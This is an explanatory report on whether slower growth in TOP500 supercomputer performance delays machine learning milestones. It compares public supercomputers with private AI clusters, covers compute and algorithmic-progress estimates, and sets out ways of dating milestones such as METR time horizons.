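# Does slower growth in supercomputer performance delay machine learning milestones, and how could we test it?

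## The question and the quantities it involves

Developers train a machine learning model by having a computer repeatedly adjust the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a body of data. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips, wired together on one site and running for weeks or months, so the largest machine a developer can get limits how much computation can go into one model. The machines on the TOP500, a twice-yearly public ranking of supercomputers, no longer gain speed as quickly as they once did. The question is whether such a slowdown delays machine learning milestones, the landmark systems by which people mark the field's progress. It matters a good deal which machines we consider, because companies train the leading models on private clusters of AI chips, and growth in the performance of those clusters had not slowed in the data to early 2025.

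The answer matters to forecasters because many of them predict dates by extrapolating compute, the amount of computation. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines is an influential example, and Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) analyzes it. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the world, and then the year in which somebody could afford that much. The amount available in any year is the product of three factors: the computation a dollar buys, the dollars somebody will spend on one model, and the gain from better algorithms. If any of these grows more slowly, the predicted date moves later.

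AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, similarly multiplies two growth rates. It forecasts that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year through 2027, with the world's stock of AI computing power growing 2.25-fold a year and the company's share of it 1.5-fold. That share can't grow forever. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, points out that once the top companies hold most of the world's chips, their growth will depend much more on how fast factories make new ones.

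Slower compute growth can delay projected milestones by years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled the trend in "time horizon", the length of software task (timed on human professionals) that an AI agent completes half the time. When they used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028, the projected date for completing month-long tasks was 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years.

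### Operations and operations per second

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is how many of these operations a machine performs per second. Heim compares a count of operations to the distance of a trip, which takes more or less time depending on the vehicle. The two terms are easy to confuse, partly because they look almost alike and partly because an awkward older unit, the petaFLOP/s-day, has FLOP/s in its name but measures a number of operations. It equals the operations a machine performs in a day at a thousand trillion per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

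Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took 3,640 of these units in 2020, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) compared that total with the speeds of machines on the TOP500. The fastest machine then on the list, Japan's Fugaku, ran at 442 petaFLOP/s and would have needed a little over a week to do the training. The hundredth-fastest would have needed about two and a half years.

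Those times are rough because the TOP500 ranks machines on calculations with 64-bit numbers, which are stored as 64 binary digits, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 16-bit numbers. Shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less time to move, and neural networks tolerate the lost accuracy well. As a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

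On AI chips the gap is wider than that rule suggests. According to NVIDIA's specifications, its H100, a chip used for many recent models, performs 67 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, about 990 trillion at 16 bits and about 1,980 trillion at 8 bits. (NVIDIA advertises double these rates for the two shorter formats, assuming that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros.) The chip is therefore about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, so a 64-bit test greatly understates how fast a cluster of H100s is for training.

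A manufacturer can also speed up training with little improvement in the kind of performance the TOP500 measures. Something similar happened between NVIDIA's flagship chips of 2017 and 2020. Lohn and Musser found that the 2020 chip offered only 5% more 32-bit operations per dollar, but that lower precision let the newest processors train two to three times faster. Further gains from lower precision are limited, because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

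### From chips to training compute

A training run is the complete process of turning an untrained model into a finished one. "Training compute" usually refers only to the compute used in the run that produced the final version. It excludes the trial runs in which researchers tested designs and settings, which can add a great deal to the total compute used.

Companies often don't publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways. One counts the operations the model's design implies: roughly six for each connection in the network, for each training example, for each pass through the data. The other starts from the hardware:

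training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × duration in seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of the advertised speed that the chips reach in practice. They spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch AI puts the typical figure for large runs at 30–50%. Meta's figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) fall inside that range. Its engineers got 43% from 8,192 H100s and 38% from 16,384, so twice the chips gave about 1.8 times the speed. (The larger configuration also handled much longer texts, so size alone may not explain the drop.)

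A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits (close to an H100), has a combined peak of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Running at 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs 10¹⁹ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is about a hundred times the compute used to train GPT-3 and a fourteenth of that used for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 as the largest known run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

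The formula also shows why growth in training compute requires bigger machines. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year. For a developer keeping up on a fixed cluster, the 100-day run would take 500 days after one year and nearly seven years after two. Utilisation can't rise above 100%, so keeping up eventually requires more chips, faster chips or both.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

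Researchers also learn to do more with the same computation. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If it is threefold, a result that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year takes 3 × 10²⁴ this year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year.

Measuring the gain is hard. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 sits at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that

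capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the return to extra compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To isolate k they looked within families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale, and got 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing one by the other and taking the exponential gives a sixfold yearly fall in the compute required. The uncertainty is enormous, from no improvement at all to fiftyfold, mostly because the three Llama families disagree about k. Anson Ho's later best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho also thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, which makes "algorithmic" a slightly misleading name.

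Algorithms and hardware are hard to treat as separate inputs because some algorithmic improvements yield large gains only at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In Ho's summary of the experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the same trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of over 20,000, but none of the experiments went beyond 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this figure is a very long extrapolation. If the pattern is even roughly right, some of what looks like algorithmic progress is due to growth in hardware and would fade if that growth stopped.

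The balance between scale and technique also depends on the model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the performance of the top models to scale, whose share rose over time from 77% to 88%. Better technique matters much more for the smallest models that reach a given score, so slower growth in supercomputer performance is unlikely to delay milestones that small models can reach.

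### How the question arose

Heim's 2021 series ended with a list of open research questions, which he presented as notes made out of curiosity, not a research agenda. He asked whether rankings such as the TOP500 are informative about the compute available for AI, and how to measure the listed machines' performance on AI tasks. During that year's chip shortage, he also asked whether manufacturing limits could slow AI, and whether they already had.

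A few months later Lohn and Musser forecast that growth in compute itself would slow. They started from a 2018 OpenAI analysis, which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. If that trend continued, a single run would cost more than the United States' entire gross domestic product by June 2026, or by May 2027 if compute per dollar doubled every two years. By the end of 2025, training one model would occupy every AI processor in every data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend had to break within two to three years, and suspected it already had, since GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted.

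Others interpreted the same few models differently. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) describe Alex Lyzhov's analysis, in which growth had nearly stalled because GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times the compute of the largest model of 2017. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues themselves estimated that the compute used by large models doubled about every ten months, but acknowledged that the apparent slowdown might be noise because their sample was small.

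The training compute of frontier language models then grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports growth of some 10,000-fold since 2020. Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling could not last, but growth was still very fast, and a forecast that treated the lull before GPT-3 as a lasting plateau would have been badly wrong.

### Lower, later or stopped

"Slower hardware delays AI" can mean that capability is lower on a given date, that the intervals between milestones grow longer, or that progress stops.

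The evidence that progress would stop entirely is weak. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute frozen, better algorithms alone would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 at the recent pace. Whitfill and colleagues model algorithmic progress as depending entirely on compute for experiments. Even in their model, algorithms keep improving when that compute is fixed, but no longer exponentially, so each milestone takes longer than the last. Lohn and Musser didn't expect progress to stop either, and pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, which needed only a few weeks on 16 of Google's AI chips.

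Capability can be lower than expected without the intervals between milestones getting longer. Suppose a chip shortage sets the industry back one year and growth then resumes at its old rate. Capability is lower on every later date than it would have been, and every later milestone comes about a year late, but the intervals between those milestones don't change. If the growth rate falls, every interval lengthens and the delay keeps growing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, estimates that halving the time horizon once, without changing its growth rate, delays the arrival of month-long tasks by 0.6 years. Doubling the time the horizon takes to double delays their arrival by 4.8 years.

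The models disagree about how much longer the gaps would become. In the equation of Ho and colleagues, fivefold yearly growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27 units of capability a year, and algorithms add 0.30. The sum, 0.57, is close to the observed 0.55. If the exponential growth rate of compute halves, so that compute rises about 2.2-fold a year, and algorithmic progress is unchanged, capability gains 0.43 units a year and a gap that used to last 12 months lasts about 16. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the same gap lasts 24 months, because slower growth in compute also slows growth in experiments, which slows algorithmic progress by the same proportion.

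## What has slowed: public supercomputers and private AI clusters

The claim that growth in supercomputer performance has slowed rests on the TOP500 list. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the notes to the June 2026 edition, the compilers made the first list in June 1993 as an exercise for a small conference in Germany. They repeated the exercise that November out of curiosity, and the list now comes out every June and November.

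The TOP500 list ranks the 500 fastest results that owners submit from running Linpack, a program that solves a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Submission is voluntary, and many owners don't take part. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes that a Linpack run takes a machine and its engineers away from paying work, and that companies would rather not show competitors the size of their largest systems. Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China had several exascale machines (10¹⁸ operations per second or more) that were missing from the list. Some of the apparent slowdown may therefore come from a change in which owners report.

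### Three curves

Analysts usually plot the speed of the fastest supercomputer, the speed of the 500th fastest and the combined speed of all 500. The fastest machine is typically one purchase by one government, so its curve moves in jumps. The 500th reflects what an ordinary large computing centre can afford, and its curve is much smoother. The combined speed depends heavily on the fastest machines, and the top ten supplied 53% of it in June 2026.

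Growth slowed first for the 500th-ranked machine. According to the list's compilers, its speed grew 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and 55% a year after that. Growth later slowed further, averaging 29% a year from June 2013 to June 2026. Over that period, the 500th machine's speed rose from 96.6 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP/s is 10¹² operations per second) to 2.66 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵). The combined speed of all 500 machines kept its earlier growth rate until June 2013. It then grew about 41% a year, from 223 petaFLOP/s to 18.74 exaFLOP/s (10¹⁸) in June 2026.

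For the first machine, the growth rate follows directly from the entries:

yearly growth factor = (final speed ÷ initial speed)^(1 ÷ years)

The top-ranked supercomputer in June 1993, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ran at 59.7 gigaFLOP/s (10⁹). China's Tianhe-2 led in June 2013 with 33.86 petaFLOP/s, a 567,000-fold gain in 20 years, or 1.94× a year. LineShine, another Chinese machine, took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaFLOP/s, 65 times Tianhe-2's speed after 13 years, or 1.38× a year. The doubling time rose from just over a year to a little over two. Ending the comparison in November 2025, when the American machine El Capitan led with 1.809 exaFLOP/s, also gives 1.38× a year, so the result does not depend on LineShine, which had not been listed before. If the earlier rate had continued, the fastest machine in June 2026 would have run at about 186 exaFLOP/s, some 85 times LineShine's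 speed.

Pilz and colleagues give a different figure, 1.45× a year between 1994 and 2023, which they take from a 2024 analysis by Benhari and colleagues. The choice of years can't explain the difference. Growth of 1.45× a year for 29 years comes to a factor of about 48,000, but the top machine on the lists went from 143 gigaFLOP/s in June 1994 to 1.194 exaFLOP/s in June 2023, a factor of more than eight million, or 1.7× a year. That is roughly what one would expect from averaging a fast period and a slow one. The 1.45× comes from a doubling time of 1.87 years, which is close to the rate since 2013 but can't be the top machine's average over the whole period. (If 1.87 were the yearly growth factor instead of the doubling time, it would fit much better, but that is a guess.) Pilz and colleagues use the figure only to show that AI clusters grew faster than the top of the list, which is true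 at either rate.

### The November 2026 list

The most recent TOP500 list appears to have barely changed. TOP500 (2026) announced on November 16 that the ten leading machines were the same as in June and that only 27 of the 500 were new, the fewest ever by a wide margin. *AMD chips power 191 supercomputers as rankings shift* (Tarre, 2026) reported 44 new machines on the June list, and The Next Platform (2025) counted 45 in November 2025.

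LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, stayed first, about 21% ahead of El Capitan. It runs entirely on general-purpose processors, without GPUs or other accelerators, the parallel chips that do most of the arithmetic in rival machines. Its engineers built it this way because American export controls kept the centre from using US-made GPUs, according to 翁 (2026) in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*.

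ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026; roughly, "the most boring TOP500 ever, but with a small Chinese surprise") reports that speeds still rose further down the list. The combined speed of all 500 machines grew 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaFLOP/s. The speed needed for 500th place rose 7.3%, and the speed needed for 50th place rose 12%. The fastest newcomer, a South Korean machine called HANGANG, ranked twelfth.

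Six months is too short to judge by. In the previous six months the sum had risen 25%, and LineShine's speed alone equals nearly three-fifths of that increase. Over the year to November 2026 the sum grew 31%, which is below its average since 2013 but far from zero. An unchanged top ten isn't strong evidence either, since Tianhe-2 once held first place for three years.

The low turnover is more informative. The two 2026 lists included 71 new machines in total, and at that rate replacing all 500 would take seven years. At the rate of the November list alone, it would take more than nine.

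### Why the list slowed

Until the mid-2000s, shrinking a transistor also cut the power it drew, so each generation of chips could run faster without running hotter. When that stopped, chipmakers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but buyers had to pay for the extra electricity and cooling. The timing fits the bend in the 500th machine's curve in 2008, but it also fits the financial crisis, so the date alone is weak evidence of the cause. The largest machines may have avoided the slowdown for another five years because their owners had more money and moved early to accelerators. That plausibly explains why the sum bent later, but the curves alone can't confirm it.

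Power consumption helps show how much of the growth came from better chips and how much from owners building larger machines. Pilz and colleagues put Tianhe-2 at 24 megawatts, and the TOP500 lists LineShine at 42.2. Speed at the top of the list has risen 65-fold since 2013, but power has risen only about 1.8-fold. Nearly all the growth therefore came from efficiency, with operations per watt rising 37-fold, or about 1.32× a year. The two power figures may treat cooling differently, which would change the efficiency estimate only a little.

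AI clusters gained efficiency at almost the same rate as public supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the clusters' 16-bit operations per watt improved 1.34× a year between 2019 and 2025. The difference was in power, which doubled every year in the leading AI clusters. Chip physics can therefore explain why growth is harder for both kinds of machine than it would have been in the 1990s, but it doesn't explain well why AI clusters grew so much faster than public supercomputers.

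Money explains the gap between public supercomputers and private AI clusters better than power limits do. Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government machines in Pilz and colleagues' data, cost about $600 million each. Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, had an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts, seven times as much power as LineShine. A public laboratory can't easily match that. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon point out in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* that a new data centre takes months to build but new power lines and generators often take much longer, so a site's power supply is often fixed years before anyone settles the computer's design. Power does limit public laboratories, but a richer owner can raise that limit.

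Owners also seem to keep their machines longer. Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*, writes that scientific centres have historically bought a new supercomputer about every five years, and the turnover in 2026 implies about seven. This alone has a limited effect. If every owner switched from a five-year to a seven-year cycle, the average machine on the list would be about a year older, and the list would fall about a year behind where it would have been. Once the switch was complete, growth would return to its former rate, so lifetimes would have to keep lengthening to depress growth since 2008. Longer lifetimes are also partly a result of the slowdown, because owners have less reason to replace a machine when the new one isn't much better for the money.

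The usual explanation for the record low in November 2026 is AI. The TOP500's organisers think that growth has moved to "AI factories", very large data centres that companies build for AI, according to 翁, who cites the American trade outlet Network World. Shilov (2026) likewise says in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that AI data centres are taking up the new hardware. This can't explain the slowdowns in growth in 2008 and 2013, which came well before companies were buying AI chips on anything like today's scale. It is a reasonable explanation for the last few lists, although it mixes two claims. Companies clearly buy a growing share of new hardware and don't submit it to the TOP500, but there is little evidence that laboratories want the hardware and can't get it because of AI.

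There is better evidence that AI has changed the chips themselves. Dongarra and colleagues compare three generations of NVIDIA hardware:

| NVIDIA chip | 64-bit, trillion operations per second | 16-bit, trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 67 | 989 |
| B200 | 40 | 2,250 |
| Vera Rubin | 33 | 4,000 |

If a laboratory replaced each of its H200s with a Vera Rubin chip, its machine would have four times the speed for training AI models but about half the peak speed for Linpack. It could fall in the TOP500 ranking even though it would be much more useful for AI.

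LineShine has the opposite profile. Dongarra (2026) puts its theoretical peak at 2.7 exaFLOP/s with 64-bit numbers and 11 with 16-bit numbers. On HPL-MxP, a variant of Linpack that allows shorter numbers if the final answer is equally accurate, it ranks only fourth, with less than half El Capitan's score. Colossus had a 16-bit peak of 198 exaFLOP/s in March 2025, 18 times LineShine's.

Colossus would probably rank first on Linpack, the benchmark the TOP500 uses, too. It had 200,000 NVIDIA chips of the H100 generation, with a combined 64-bit peak of about 13 exaFLOP/s. Microsoft's Eagle, which is on the list and also uses H100s, reaches 66% of its peak on Linpack. At that efficiency Colossus would score about 9 exaFLOP/s, four times the score of the list's leader, and it would still rank first at a third of that efficiency.

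### Growth in the AI clusters

Pilz and colleagues built their dataset to cover machines missing from the TOP500. They define an AI supercomputer, or AI cluster, as a system on one campus that uses chips suited to training AI models and has at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its time. They ran automated web searches for every 12-day window from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the results, and checked each candidate by hand. This gave them about 500 clusters. They calculate a cluster's performance by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's advertised peak performance, whereas a Linpack score is measured on the working machine.

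Across 57 clusters that each ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up, performance at 16 bits grew 2.5× a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7). The number of chips per cluster and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6× a year. Chips in general improved more slowly, by 1.38× a year at 16 bits, probably because the leading clusters use the best chips available rather than average ones. Hardware cost rose 1.9× a year after inflation. In January 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government machine with about 28,000 chips that drew 13 megawatts and cost about $200 million. Six years later it was Colossus, which had seven times as many chips and cost 35 times as much.

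The performance of the leading company clusters grew 2.7× a year, compared with 1.9× for the leading government and academic ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022). Companies' share of total performance in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

The 1.9× growth figure for public supercomputers covers some of the same machines as the top of the TOP500, where growth since 2013 has been only 1.38×. The periods and methods differ, but a good part of the gap must come from the lower-precision arithmetic used for AI work. Public supercomputers' AI performance has been growing faster than their Linpack scores.

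The 2.5× estimate comes from a dataset that covers only 10–20% of the world's AI cluster capacity, and coverage is uneven, with about half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's. Low coverage would bias the growth rate only if the share covered changed over time. If the searches missed a larger share of the big clusters in 2019 than in 2024, the true growth was slower than estimated. Pilz and colleagues also found several machines from 2017 and 2018 well above their trend line, so an earlier starting point would probably have given a lower rate. However, the dataset includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, which matter most for frontier models.

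The record also grew less steadily than a trend line suggests. In their data, the leading machine's performance rose sevenfold in five years, from 3.46 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in June 2019 to 2.43 × 10¹⁹ in June 2024, which is less than 1.5× a year. Nine months later, Colossus reached eight times the June 2024 figure. Someone tracking only the leading machine might well have concluded, wrongly, in mid-2024 that growth in AI clusters had slowed.

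The evidence for 2026 is weaker. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their trends to project that the leading cluster in June 2026 would have about 300,000 chips with the combined performance of 500,000 H100s, draw 600 megawatts and cost $14 billion. The dataset can't be used to check these projections, because Epoch AI has retired it in favour of a new database of data centres.

According to more recent Epoch AI figures that 翁 cites, the amount of AI computing power installed each quarter across the industry is growing 2.5× a year, and the world now has the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, or about 75 times Colossus. These figures make a general slowdown in AI hardware unlikely, but they don't show that the largest single cluster kept pace, because companies also spread chips over many sites to serve their users.

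### What counts as a slowdown

People use "slowdown" for at least three different situations. Let g be the factor by which the performance of some class of machine grows in a year. In a slowdown proper, g falls but stays above 1, so machines keep improving, but more slowly. If g equals 1, performance has stopped growing, and if g is below 1, it is falling.

Growth in the speed of the top-ranked machine on the TOP500 has slowed in this sense, from g = 1.94 to g = 1.38. In absolute terms, the top speed still rose about 64 times as much in the 13 slow years after June 2013 as in the 20 fast years before. It did not rise between June and November 2026, as happens whenever nobody submits a faster machine. None of the three TOP500 curves fell over that year. Shrinking capacity is more likely to affect a particular group, such as a laboratory whose old machine fails before the replacement arrives,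 or a country that loses access to imported chips.

The difference matters for AI because a developer whose largest machine still grows 1.4× a year (g = 1.4) can train a somewhat bigger model each year in the same time. If g is 1, hardware no longer increases the size of model the developer can train in that time, and if g is below 1, hardware reduces it.

A slowdown also has to be measured over several years, because new machines arrive in jumps, and against earlier growth in the same series and the same arithmetic. Comparing 64-bit growth in 2026 with 16-bit growth in 2020 would produce a "slowdown" that reflects only the change of units. The number of new machines on a list isn't a growth rate. The November 2026 list had the fewest new machines on record, but its total performance rose.

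By this standard the main series compare as follows:

| Series | Arithmetic | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500, first machine | 64-bit, measured | 1993–2013 | 1.94× |
| TOP500, first machine | 64-bit, measured | 2013–2026 | 1.38× |
| TOP500, 500th machine | 64-bit, measured | 1994–2008 | 1.90× |
| TOP500, 500th machine | 64-bit, measured | 2013–2026 | 1.29× |
| TOP500, sum | 64-bit, measured | 2013–2026 | 1.41× |
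| Leading public AI clusters (Pilz and colleagues) | 16-bit, theoretical peak | 2019–early 2025 | 1.9× |
| Leading company AI clusters (Pilz and colleagues) | 16-bit, theoretical peak | 2019–early 2025 | 2.7× |

The last series is the one to use for frontier AI because it covers the kind of cluster and arithmetic that the largest training runs use. Even this series gives only an upper limit on the performance used in training, since Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company clusters had about ten times the performance the largest training runs needed. The series may also need replacing soon. Developers reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5 across several clusters, and if that becomes normal, a company's total stock of connected chips will matter more than its largest site.

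The TOP500 is still useful for the years before 2019, for which Pilz and colleagues have too little data to fit a trend. Speeds in different number formats rose more or less together until chipmakers added circuits for short formats, so Linpack used to be a fair guide to hardware progress in general. It is still a reasonable guide to what government laboratories can buy for simulation. But we can't assume that the TOP500 slowdown applies to frontier AI. The company series shows no slowdown between 2019 and early 2025, so it has no slow period to compare with a fast one. Any historical test has to use either older hardware, where the slowdowns are real but less closely linked to AI training, or developers who had less access to hardware than their rivals.

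## What counts as a milestone, and how to time the gaps between them

To test whether slower hardware growth delays milestones, we need a dated list of milestones. People draw up such lists in four main ways. They rely on experts or citation counts, pick out training runs that set a record for compute, note when a model first reaches a chosen score on a benchmark (a standard test), or mark off equal steps on a continuous scale of capability. Eight invented models show how much the choice matters:

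| Model | Month of release | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Capability score | On experts' list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 100 | yes |
| B | 6 | 3 | 104 | no |
| C | 12 | 2 | 111 | yes |
| D | 16 | 10 | 108 | yes |
| E | 22 | 5 | 120 | yes |
| F | 26 | 8 | 124 | yes |
| G | 30 | 9 | 130 | yes |
| H | 40 | 40 | 133 | yes |

The experts' list has seven milestones in 40 months, so the mean interval is 6.7 months. If only compute records count, the milestones are A, B, D and H, and the mean interval is 13.3 months. If the milestones are the first scores of 105 and 125, the only interval is the 18 months from C to G. If they are ten-point steps starting at 100, the milestones are A, C, E and G, which are 10 months apart on average.

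Whether progress appears to be slowing also depends on the rule. The gaps between record runs grow from 6 months to 10 and then 24, while the gaps between ten-point steps shrink from 12 months to 10 and then 8. If chips had become scarce around month 16, a researcher using record runs would conclude that the shortage delayed milestones, but one using ten-point steps would conclude that it didn't.

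### Lists of notable systems

Sevilla and colleagues compiled 123 "milestone" models from 1952 to 2022. A model had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important improvement on earlier results, or use in a notable setting. These criteria are hard to apply to new models, so the team chose models from 2020 onward subjectively. Because the standard changes in 2020, intervals before and after that year aren't strictly comparable.

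Epoch AI maintains a much larger database today. It marks a model as notable if the model has over 5,000 citations, a million monthly users, state-of-the-art results on a recognised benchmark, a high training cost or comparable historical significance, and its staff can add others at their discretion. (The Epoch AI page that introduces the data still gives 1,000 citations.)

The main advantage of such lists is their range. They can include a 1950s learning machine, an image classifier and DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, none of which could take the tests researchers now give language models. They can also include neural networks that did worse than rival methods at the time but shaped later work.

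But lists gain entries faster as the field grows. In June 2026, Epoch AI's full database, including models that aren't notable, had 283 language and vision models from 2010 to 2018 and 2,337 from 2018 onward. The rate rose from about 35 a year to about 275, so the average gap between entries fell from ten days to little more than one. Some of the increase comes from growth in the number of researchers and some from Epoch AI's more thorough coverage of recent years, so it doesn't mean that landmark advances were coming eight times as fast.

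A strict citation rule has the opposite bias for the most recent models, which have had little time to collect 5,000 citations. A list based on citations alone would include fewer recent models, so it would appear to show a slowdown whether or not there was one.

### Record training runs

A record training run is one that used more compute than any before it. This rule is precise, but one unusually large project can distort the series of records for years. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, was the 2017 model that made growth up to GPT-3 look stalled. It used so much compute that it left almost no room for a new record in the two and a half years before GPT-3, although language models improved a great deal in that time.

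Sevilla and colleagues counted seven record-setting models between 2016 and 2022. When they left out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, the count rose to nine because smaller runs then became records. That would shorten the mean interval between records by about a quarter. They warned against fitting trends to record runs for this reason.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 pose a different problem. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the largest GPT up to then. GPT-5 followed in August and was better, but it probably used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers had recently learned to get much more out of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The new methods trained models to reason at length before answering, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that they cut the initial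 training needed for a given performance about tenfold. In its example, a developer that had been spending $200 million on initial training and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million on initial training and the same $2 million on post-training.

A record-compute rule would therefore exclude GPT-5 and might include GPT-4.5, which was not the most capable model even at release. Epoch AI scores GPT-4.5 at 137.6 and GPT-5 at 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's o1, which came out two months before GPT-4.5, scores 142.7.

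Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are counted, since the company's estimated spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The case therefore doesn't show that compute had stopped mattering. It is also unclear how much compute to count for each model. If a large model writes training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could reasonably include the compute that went into the larger one.

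The mismatch was not limited to one company. According to the same analysis, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year. The models that set compute records in that period were largely different from those that set performance records.

### First crossings of a threshold

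Choosing a score in advance and waiting for a model to reach it avoids the subjectivity of a list and ties the milestone to what a system can do. However, a single benchmark supplies few thresholds before the best models approach full marks, after which further progress doesn't show up. In Go, the obvious threshold was beating the best human players. Once AlphaGo had done that, the game had no comparable threshold for timing the next interval.

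Famous open problems in mathematics have the same limitation, because they don't come in evenly spaced grades of difficulty. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. It is hard to think of a clearer milestone, but we could learn little about the pace of progress from the time between this solution and the next one.

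The result also shows that the training total can miss a lot of computation. Ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours, or about 100 agent-years, all after training, so a rule based on training runs would record nothing on the day of the proof. Because agents can run on chips spread over many sites, a developer's total stock of chips may limit this kind of work more than the size of its largest cluster does.

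### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known continuous measure, the time horizon. Its staff pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each model METR fits a curve, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

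log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the model's ability and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). It measures difficulty, and an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Nor does it mean even odds on every such task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

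In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. These figures depend on the tasks. METR had just expanded its set from 170 to 228, and on the old set the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. Single intervals moved much more. The table combines METR's estimates with release dates from Epoch AI:

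| Horizon | First model to reach it, old tasks | First model to reach it, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | o3, 16 April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 |
| 2 hours | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | o3, 16 April 2025 |
| 4 hours | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 |

On the old tasks, the two doublings took 113 and 109 days, which looks steady. On the new tasks, they took 51 and 222 days, which looks like a severe slowdown. The difference arises because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 only just passed their milestones on the new tasks, reaching 60 and 121 minutes.

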